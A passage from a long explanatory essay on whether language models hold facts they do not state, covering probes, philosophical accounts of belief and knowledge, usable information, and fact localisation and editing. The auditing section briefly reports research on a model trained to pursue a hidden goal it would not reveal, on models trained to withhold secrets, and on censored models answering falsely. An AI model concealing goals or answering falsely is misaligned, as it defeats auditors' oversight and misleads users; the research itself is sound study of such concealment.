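# Whether a trained model holds facts that its outputs do not state

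## Parameters, activations and outputs: where an unstated fact could be

A large language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Suppose someone asks a model where a certain musician was born, and the model names the wrong city or replies that it has no information. This reply alone doesn't show whether the model holds the right answer. The training text may never have mentioned the musician, or the model might name the right city if the question were asked in another form. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what is inside a model and where in it a fact could be.

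### From text to probabilities

Models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. The model's output is this text, or the probabilities used to choose it. Some models also generate reasoning tokens that the user does not see, so a fact can appear in text the model has produced but not in the reply.

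A model uses two kinds of numbers to turn an input into probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters, or weights, until the model predicts its training text well. After training, they define the model and stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a particular input, so they change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A token enters as a list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe a step that amounts to this:

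h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities. The weights determine what each layer adds, and the vectors are activations, so a fact in the weights can reach the output only through the activations.

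DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers, 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in an added memory module. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The model uses only about 16 billion parameters to generate each token, so a fact could in principle be stored in weights that the model doesn't use when answering a particular question.

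### One birthplace, several situations

The simplest kind of fact has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that models encode but do not express, gives the example of France, capital, Paris. The example used here is an invented fact about an imaginary cellist, Nora Velinga, whose birthplace is Trieste. A question about her birthplace contains the subject and the relation, and anyone can compare the reply with the object, allowing for variants such as "the city of Trieste".

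In the easiest case, the user asks where Velinga was born and the model replies "Trieste". Even this is imperfect evidence that the model holds the fact, since it could guess an Adriatic city from the surname. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tested relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label.

The model may also reply "Vienna" to that question and "Trieste" to a different one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the text of an article up to the point just before the answer, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it from there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. On stand-alone questions, without a reasoning stage, the same models failed on 26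 to 34 per cent. Rewording alone made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, but the direction of the question mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. If the training text mentions Velinga only in lists of people from Trieste, a question that starts from her name reverses the order of that text.

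Training can also suppress an answer. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that usually refuse questions about politically sensitive events or answer them falsely, but sometimes answer correctly.

Overriding a model's refusal can also bring out an invention as easily as a suppressed truth. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default produces a reply such as "not enough information". Activity associated with familiar names switches this mechanism off, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" activity for Batkin, the model invented the claim that he plays chess.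 A tester who pushes a model past "I don't know" and gets "Trieste" therefore still has to rule out a guess.

The model may also rank the right answer highest and fail to produce it. This sounds paradoxical, but arithmetic is enough to bring it about. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

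Suppose the model splits Trieste into "Tri" and "este", and Vienna into "Vi" and "enna". After the question, it gives "Vi" a probability of 0.40 and "Tri" 0.30. "Vi" could also begin Vicenza and other places, so "enna" follows it with a probability of only 0.50, whereas "este" follows "Tri" with a probability of 0.95. Trieste as a whole then has a probability of 0.285 and Vienna 0.20. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token at each step, so it picks "Vi" and produces Vienna.

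Real errors do cluster at the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open models on trivia and similar questions, and supplied only the first token of the right answer. When the answer had two or more tokens, this cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two-thirds of these errors where the model had ranked the right token second to fifth, and under a third where the model had ranked it below the top thousand. But the cue is also a hint. Few cities begin with "Tri", so a model with only a vague association between Velinga and northern Italy could finish the word. Sok and colleagues therefore call such errors "cue-recoverable" and do not treat the correction alone as proof that the model encodes the fact. Multiple-choice questions give away more, since they include the right answer among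 the options. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in that format, though most models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to generate the answer.

Sometimes the right answer shows up only in the activations. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When prompted to judge candidate answers one at a time, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. A probe on its activations scored both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion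 parameters, in about 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored it above all the wrong candidates.

How much a probe's result shows about the model is open to dispute, because the probe is added to the model and contributes to the result. As Barez and colleagues put it, probing tests what information can be decoded from the activations, but whether the model uses that information is a causal question that takes an intervention to answer. An intervention deliberately changes weights or activations to see whether the model's behaviour also changes.

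Finally, "Trieste" may merely follow from other facts that the model holds. Suppose no training text gives Velinga's birthplace, but one mentions that she comes from the same city as the novelist Italo Svevo, and many others record that Svevo was born in Trieste. A model that combines these facts can give her birthplace without having read it. Anthropic traced such a combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared first and led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step affected the answer.

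A model can also hold both premises of an inference without combining them. It seems too generous to say that it then holds the conclusion, since by that standard a model that holds the rules of chess would also hold the best move in every position. In practice it is hard to tell inference from recall. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that a model failed to complete in their original context but answered correctly after reasoning. They suggest that the model may have inferred the answer from other facts it encodes, through step-by-step reasoning or an educated guess, or that their test of encoding may have missed the fact. Such cases were uncommon. In models built for reasoning, a reasoning stage recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

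### Weights, prompt and search

A model can also take a fact from the text it is given. If a user pasted in a concert programme that gives Velinga's birthplace and then asked about it, the model would answer "Trieste", but this would be no evidence about its weights. The fact came in as tokens and exists in the activations while the model processes that text. DeepSeek's model, for instance, accepts up to a million tokens at once and keeps some of the numbers it computes for each token, 890 bytes per token in its main store, to avoid computing them again. An operator can save these numbers to disk for reuse, but they apply only to that text, and saving them does not change the weights.

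When a model uses a search tool, software fetches a web page and puts its text into the prompt, and the model reads the fact from there. DeepSeek's "memory module", despite its name, consists of parameters set by training, so a fact in it is in the weights rather than the prompt.

A model can be trained to hold few facts in its parameters and rely almost entirely on the text it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained for this purpose on anonymised text. On LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way scored 40.3 per cent with no supporting text, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8. Commercial models are a less extreme case. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with and without a search tool. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 per cent from its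 weights alone and 73.2 with search, and GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7. The gaps do not measure how much search adds, because the two tests use different questions and the researchers chose those in the weights-only test because they were hard for other models. But the results show that a product with search can correctly answer many questions that its model gets wrong on its own.

Testing what the weights hold therefore requires switching off the search tool and keeping the answer out of the prompt. This applies to probes too: if the concert programme is in the prompt, a probe that finds "Trieste" in the activations may only be detecting information from the programme.

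### Who needs the answer

Auditors who test models for dangerous abilities or concealed aims cannot treat a model's replies as a full account of what it holds. Anthropic reports that researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but its activations contained signs of it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exercise with models trained to withhold a piece of information, such as a particular word or the user's gender. Gekhman and colleagues raise a more ordinary concern, that information a model never discloses in testing could later reach someone who was not meant to have it.

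Authors, publishers and other rightholders want to know whether a model contains their work. If a developer blocks a song lyric from appearing in replies but leaves the weights unchanged, a rightholder cannot tell from the replies whether the model still contains a copy.

People who ask a company to delete facts about themselves face a similar problem. If Velinga were real and had asked for her birthplace to be deleted, a model that no longer named the city might have lost the fact or might only have stopped stating it.

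## What it means for a model to hold a fact

Whether a model has lost Velinga's birthplace or only stopped stating it depends on what counts as holding a fact. Philosophers debated this long before language models existed, using chess programs and human memory as examples, and their standards lead to different answers even in this simple case.

### Information that nothing spells out

In 1977 the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit rule to bring the queen out early.

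A language model could behave similarly. Suppose it writes stories about Velinga's childhood and keeps including a harbour, coffee houses and the bora, the wind that blows through Trieste. A reader who assumes that the model "thinks" she grew up in Trieste will predict the next story well, even if no state inside the model represents her birthplace.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) uses Dennett's example to separate several ways in which a system can have information that no symbol in it expresses. The information may come from the order of a program's steps. If a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, then when it checks them it has the information that the power supply is fine. Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. A list of left and right turns leads to a particular house only on certain streets, and nobody could work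 out the address from the list alone. Or a program may carry out a rule without representing it. Cummins compares a chess machine that only executes an instruction to move its queen early with a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but has no belief about stretching. For him, a belief requires at least a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against.

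This makes it hard to count a model's weights as beliefs. A language model runs on its weights, much as the chess machine runs on its instructions, rather than reading them. By Cummins's test, the model could count as believing that Velinga was born in Trieste only when it computes activations that stand for Trieste and uses them in a further step, such as naming the region she comes from. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) instead holds that a network's activations encode the beliefs that are active at a given moment, and that its weights encode standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. On that view, a model could believe that Velinga was born in Trieste even when nobody is asking about her.

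Explicitness may also come in degrees. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties it to how much computation a system needs to extract the information. The numeral 5 gives the number more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, though the difference is smaller for a reader who has memorised the powers of five. *Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps the continuous scale but also requires the system to be structured in a certain way, so easy access isn't enough. On a scale like Kirsh's, a model that goes straight from Velinga to Trieste holds the birthplace more explicitly than one that has to go through Italo Svevo.

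### Tacit beliefs and dispositions

People seem to believe many things they have never thought about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, which most people would accept at once. If beliefs are stored representations, this one is presumably tacit, meaning that a person can easily derive it from what is stored.

Hartry Field and William Lycan were among the philosophers who discussed tacit belief in the 1970s and 1980s. If people tacitly believe whatever they can easily derive from their other beliefs, their tacit beliefs are endless. Anyone who believes that Velinga was born in Trieste can easily derive that she was not born in Vienna, in Graz or on the Moon. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which makes a full list of its beliefs infinitely long. The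 word "easily" is meant to limit the list, but it gives no clear cut-off. Deriving Velinga's birthplace from Svevo's in one step seems easy, but it is much less clear whether a model tacitly believes that she was born in Trieste if it reaches that answer only after several pages of reasoning.

Heal (1994) sets a stricter requirement for crediting someone with tacit knowledge of a theory. Each proposition in the theory must have its own element inside the person, which mediates between explicit premises and explicit conclusions, and the causal relations among these elements must match the logical relations among the propositions. An experimenter could test a model for this by disabling whatever encodes Svevo's birthplace. If the model derives Velinga's birthplace from Svevo's, its answer about hers should change too. The requirement also rules out the infinite list of propositions, since a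 finite network cannot have a separate element for each one.

On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be prone to act and react as if it were true. This includes agreeing when someone states it, relying on it when making plans, and showing surprise if it turns out false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. His behaviour is normal in every respect, so it seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines, whatever is inside his head. These accounts can allow someone endlessly many beliefs, because they don't count stored items and a single disposition can show itself in endlessly many situations.

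Schwitzgebel (2012) argues in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that having an attitude is primarily a matter of having a certain profile of dispositions. A model that replies "Vienna" to one question about Velinga and "Trieste" to another fits part of the profile for believing each answer. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in people "in-between believing", and Chalmers suggests that the term may suit models whose answers depend on the prompt.

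Concealment is harder for dispositional accounts to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care never to show it. One reply is to include private dispositions, such as what the Muscovite would say in inner speech. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) already included dispositions to have certain experiences and thoughts alongside outward behaviour. A model trained to refuse questions about Velinga might likewise name Trieste in its hidden reasoning. But if models have no experiences, they could have at most the non-experiential dispositions.

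Representational accounts deal with concealment more easily. On these accounts, a believer has an internal representation with the right content, and it is available for inference and planning. A model could therefore still represent the birthplace after training has stopped it from stating it. Some philosophers think beliefs resemble sentences, and others think they resemble maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas changing one sentence leaves the others as they were until someone works out what follows. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts less well when a question reverses the order of the source text. This fits the sentence view better than the map view, though it is indirect evidence about what is inside the model.

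Kaye (1990) combines the two approaches by treating a belief as a disposition to use an appropriate representation in reasoning and decisions, whether or not that representation is stored. A model that constructs "Trieste" from Svevo each time and then relies on it would count as having a belief.

### What an unlimited decoder can find

Looking for a representation requires a decoder, meaning a procedure for reading it, and a flexible enough decoder can read almost anything out of almost anything. For example, shifting the letters of BANANAS forward through the alphabet by 18, 17, 21, 4, 5, 19 and 12 places, going back to A after Z, gives TRIESTE. Seven other numbers give BOLOGNA. Nobody would conclude that BANANAS contains Velinga's birthplace, because the answer came from the choice of numbers. A flexible enough decoder can likewise supply the answer when reading a model's weights, so the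 claim that "the weights contain X" is empty unless we limit the decoder.

Part of the remedy is to settle on a decoder first and then test it on people who weren't in the data used to build it, with controls to check that a probe hasn't learned the answers itself. This still leaves open how much computation the decoder may do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, such messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

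Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of permitted decoders, V. Let Y be what the decoder has to predict, such as a musician's birthplace, and X the data it receives, such as activations. A decoder f assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The best decoder in the family has the lowest average penalty:

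H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

∅ means that the decoder receives no data. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which decoders in the family may only approach.) The usable information I_V is the amount by which the data reduce the penalty. The family must also allow a decoder to ignore its input, which ensures that I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is Shannon's measure.

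A tiny cipher shows how much depends on V. Imagine that, across a large group of musicians, two activations a and b are each 0 or 1 at random. Musicians for whom they differ come from Trieste, and those for whom they match come from Vienna:

| a (encrypted text) | b (key) | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Vienna |
| 0 | 1 | Trieste |
| 1 | 0 | Trieste |
| 1 | 1 | Vienna |

Without data, the best decoder gives each city a probability of one half, for an average penalty of 1 bit. A decoder that can compare a with b always gets the city right, so its penalty is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit. If V contains only linear decoders, which add up a and b with fixed weights and convert the sum into a probability, the usable information is 0. A higher a indicates Trieste when b is 0 and Vienna when b is 1, so the two effects cancel and the best linear decoder still gives each city a probability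 of one half.

Suppose the model's next layer computes a third number, c, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. A linear decoder can read the city from c, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit even though the model has received nothing new about the musicians. By Shannon's measure, processing data can never add information. Xu and colleagues justify their different measure by arguing that people and machine-learning systems find decrypted text more useful than encrypted text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same point to neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can carry a lot of information in total but little that a given decoder can use.

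These quantities are averages over many cases. For a single musician, researchers use a pointwise version, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also sets out. It compares the probabilities that the best decoders give to the right answer with and without the data:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ f′[x](y) − log₂ f[∅](y)

If the activations raise the decoder's probability for Trieste from a quarter to a half, the value is 1 bit. If they lower it from a quarter to an eighth, the value is −1 bit, which means the decoder predicts Trieste better without them.

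People must choose V to suit their question, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A company that wants to know whether ordinary users can learn the birthplace might allow only questions in plain language. To find out whether a determined attacker could learn it, the company would have to allow probes and further training too. A researcher who wants to know what the model itself can use has reason to allow nothing stronger than the model's remaining layers. A larger family also has a statistical drawback. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimates from a sample, and the bound gets looser as the family becomes more complex.

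### Four standards for a belief-like state

A simple decoder may still detect something other than what the model treats as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to some degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a representation that separates true statements from false ones and that the model uses to produce its output.

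Accuracy means that the readout is mostly right where the model ought to be right. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model unless true beliefs help explain why it performs well. A tester would first try the readout on well-documented musicians, and trust it about Velinga only if it was mostly right about them. But on any usable test set, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell selected probes for accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy of such probes on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60.

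A readout is coherent if it assigns consistent probabilities to related statements. If it gives "Velinga was born in Trieste" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1 and "Trieste is Velinga's birthplace" about 0.9. Testers can check this without knowing where Velinga was born. But coherence is a weak test because it doesn't depend on which statements are true. The statements that most Westerners believe also form a roughly coherent set, so a probe that tracked popular opinion could pass.

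Uniformity requires one way of reading truth to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It matters mainly because it would let testers apply a readout in areas where they don't already know the answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found somewhat discouraging evidence. In some cases, the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements differed even between closely related kinds of sentences, such as positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity and think better methods may find a more complicated common scheme.

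Testing the standard of use requires an intervention. A researcher could alter the activations for "Velinga was born in Trieste" so that the readout changes from true to false, and then ask the model which city should put up a plaque at her birthplace. If the model stops answering "Trieste", it was probably using the representation. Marks and Tegmark ran this type of test with direct true-or-false questions. Open-ended behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that aims to deceive also has to keep track of the truth, so believing that Velinga was born in Trieste could lead it to answer "Vienna".

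These standards are stricter than some purposes require. A model's weights could make "Trieste" a very likely continuation of "Velinga was born in" even if the model had no general way of marking statements as true. The model would not count as believing the fact, but anyone could still get the birthplace from it, which matters to a person who has asked for deletion.

### Five definitions of knowledge

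Knowledge is usually thought to require more than true belief. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. In most of them, a model believes a statement if it assigns that statement high confidence relative to the alternatives (in this example, Trieste relative to other cities). They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

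| Definition, and the philosopher it draws on | What the Velinga case would need | Survey response |
|---|---|---|
| True belief in a consistent system (Sartwell) | Confidence in Trieste and in everything that follows from it, with no belief that contradicts it | 49% of philosophers disagreed; 52% of computer scientists agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | Confidence in Trieste, plus a training document or reasoning that supports it | 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
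| Knowledge as a basic notion (Williamson) | The birthplace in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | Confidence in Trieste that comes only from aiming at the truth | 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed |
| Belief that supports correct predictions (Austin) | Probable confidence in Trieste and in the consequences relevant to the task | 60% of philosophers disagreed; computer scientists split, 36% against and 31% for |

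A model can know a fact under one definition and not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore failed the consistent-system definition of knowing that platypuses are mammals. It met the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Its answer also counted as justified, since the model gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked.

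No model or person would meet the strictest definition, because "everything that follows" from a birthplace includes an endless list of tacit beliefs. A model could meet the justification requirement by guessing Trieste from a surname and then making up a biography to support the guess. Chalmers cites evidence that models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they reached an answer. Fierro and colleagues knew of no research that had identified a knowledge bank inside a language model. If the bank simply means whatever the model states, a model that names Vienna "knows" that too. Gekhman and colleagues instead define knowledge as the extent to which a model scores right answers above wrong ones.

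When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes.

### Propositions and attitudes

Finding the concepts "Velinga", "born" and "Trieste" in a model's activations doesn't show that the model holds the fact that Velinga was born in Trieste, because the same concepts could be active while it processes the sentence "Velinga was not born in Trieste". Even if the activations represent the complete proposition, the model may not believe it. It might be drafting a novel in which she comes from Trieste. Chalmers therefore calls for *propositional interpretability*, which would identify both the proposition and the model's attitude towards it, such as belief, supposition or desire. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would use the computational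 facts about a model to list its attitudes over time. One entry might record that the model judges, with a confidence of 0.8, that Velinga was born in Trieste.

Chalmers draws on two principles for deciding what a state represents, one based on what the state correlates with and the other on how the system then uses it. Correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so many theories now combine the two. The environment may matter too. If two cellists were called Nora Velinga, the numbers inside the model might not determine which one its fact was about. That could depend on which cellist the training texts described.

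A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), doubts that there is always a single correct log to recover. It revives an argument from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. A model that says "Vienna" might believe that Velinga was born there and aim to be truthful, or believe that she was born in Trieste and aim to hide it. Probes and interventions can often separate these two, but the abstract argues that more than one interpretation may fit even when the interpreter can use the agent's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. It concludes that philosophers must either give up the idea that interpretation fixes belief or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. The objection has less force against the claim that a specified decoder recovers "Trieste",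 because that claim doesn't depend on the model's desires.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some sceptics think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. A model trained to predict text might also track the truth, because doing so improves its predictions. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their standards, in which case they see little use in attributing beliefs to models.

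Another objection is that belief requires a mind, and perhaps consciousness or understanding, which models lack. Chalmers responds by defining "generalised" attitudes that require none of these. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target for it, although few people would say it has beliefs. In this generalised sense, "belief" implies much less than it does when applied to people. Chalmers thinks there are several legitimate notions of belief, so disputes over which is the real one are partly about words.

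Unreliability is a weaker reason to doubt that models have beliefs, since people also get many things wrong. A model that always names Vienna as Velinga's birthplace, however the question is worded, seems to have a false belief, whereas one whose answer changes with the wording may have no settled belief about her at all. In either case, a suitable decoder could still recover "Trieste" from the model's weights, just as a printed encyclopedia can contain her birthplace without having beliefs.

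## How the weights store facts and recall them

During training, the model predicts the next token of each text, and the training procedure then changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. If a text contains "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste", these changes make "Trieste" more likely after the words that precede it. Other texts change many of the same weights. Unlike an encyclopedia, the weights have no headings to show where her birthplace is stored, so researchers have had to work that out by experimenting on trained models.

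### Keys and values

The MLP part of a transformer layer, also called the feed-forward layer, holds about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that it works as a memory made of pairs. Each pair has a key, which matches certain inputs, and a value, which makes certain next tokens more likely. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the output is, apart from a constant term:

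FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

The product x · k is large when the input points in the same direction as the key, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The layer therefore adds up its values, each weighted by how well the input matches that value's key.

Suppose the input matches one key with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of 1.5. Per unit of weight, the first value adds 1 to Vienna's score and 0.8 to Trieste's, and the second adds 1 to Venice's and 0.8 to Trieste's. The totals are 2 for Vienna, 1.5 for Venice and 2.8 for Trieste, so Trieste has the highest score although neither value ranks it first.

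Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. The keys were easier to interpret. For each of 160 sampled keys, graduate students read the training passages that matched it best and found at least one recurring pattern. Lower-layer keys mostly responded to wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while upper-layer keys responded more to topics, such as television programmes.

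A single key-value pair therefore rarely stores a whole fact. Recent work keeps the formula but looks for facts in larger units. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes recall as a link between directions in activation space. On this account, the weights connect a direction that stands for Michael Jordan to directions that stand for facts about him. A direction can involve many neurons, so the link between Velinga and Trieste could be spread over many keys and values.

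### From the name to the answer

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Nora Velinga was born in", the activations at the end of her name can't reflect the words "was born in". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that the model still retrieves many facts about the subject at the end of the subject's name. They studied two open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completed with "Apple".

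To see what the activations at the end of the name contained, the researchers converted them into a ranking of tokens, as the model does after its last layer. For Velinga, the top 50 tokens might include "cello", "Italy" and "Trieste". They then measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share grew from layer to layer until it was close to half. Removing the contributions of the early MLP layers cut the share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2, and removing those of attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

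The model still has to pick the attribute that answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's last token from receiving information from selected earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, with the effect peaking in later layers. So the last token receives the relation first and then the subject's relevant attribute. In 68 per cent of the prompts to GPT-2, the final answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer. At the subject, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average.

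Attention layers can store facts as well as move information that the MLP layers have retrieved. In 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) stored the link between subject and answer in its own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the heads into three types. Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and sometimes contribute attributes other than the one requested. Relation heads attend to the relation and don't favour the right answer for that subject over other answers. Mixed heads attend to both. The model adds up their contributions, so it could store the link from Velinga to Trieste and still answer "Vienna" if heads that respond to "was born in" favour common birthplaces strongly enough.

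### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a widely used method for locating facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the activations.
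2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as these enter the model. The model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the right answer becomes more probable again, the restored activation carried information that the model needed. The measure is a simple difference:

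effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or about 54 per cent of the drop.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at this token. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name.

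They then tested this idea by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Here the key is the whole pattern of activity inside the layer, not a single neuron's weights. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first need a key for the subject, k\*. They get it by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activity at the last token. Next, they search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The search penalises values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. Finally, they change the matrix:

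Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals the intended value v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and using it keeps changes to other stored values small. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

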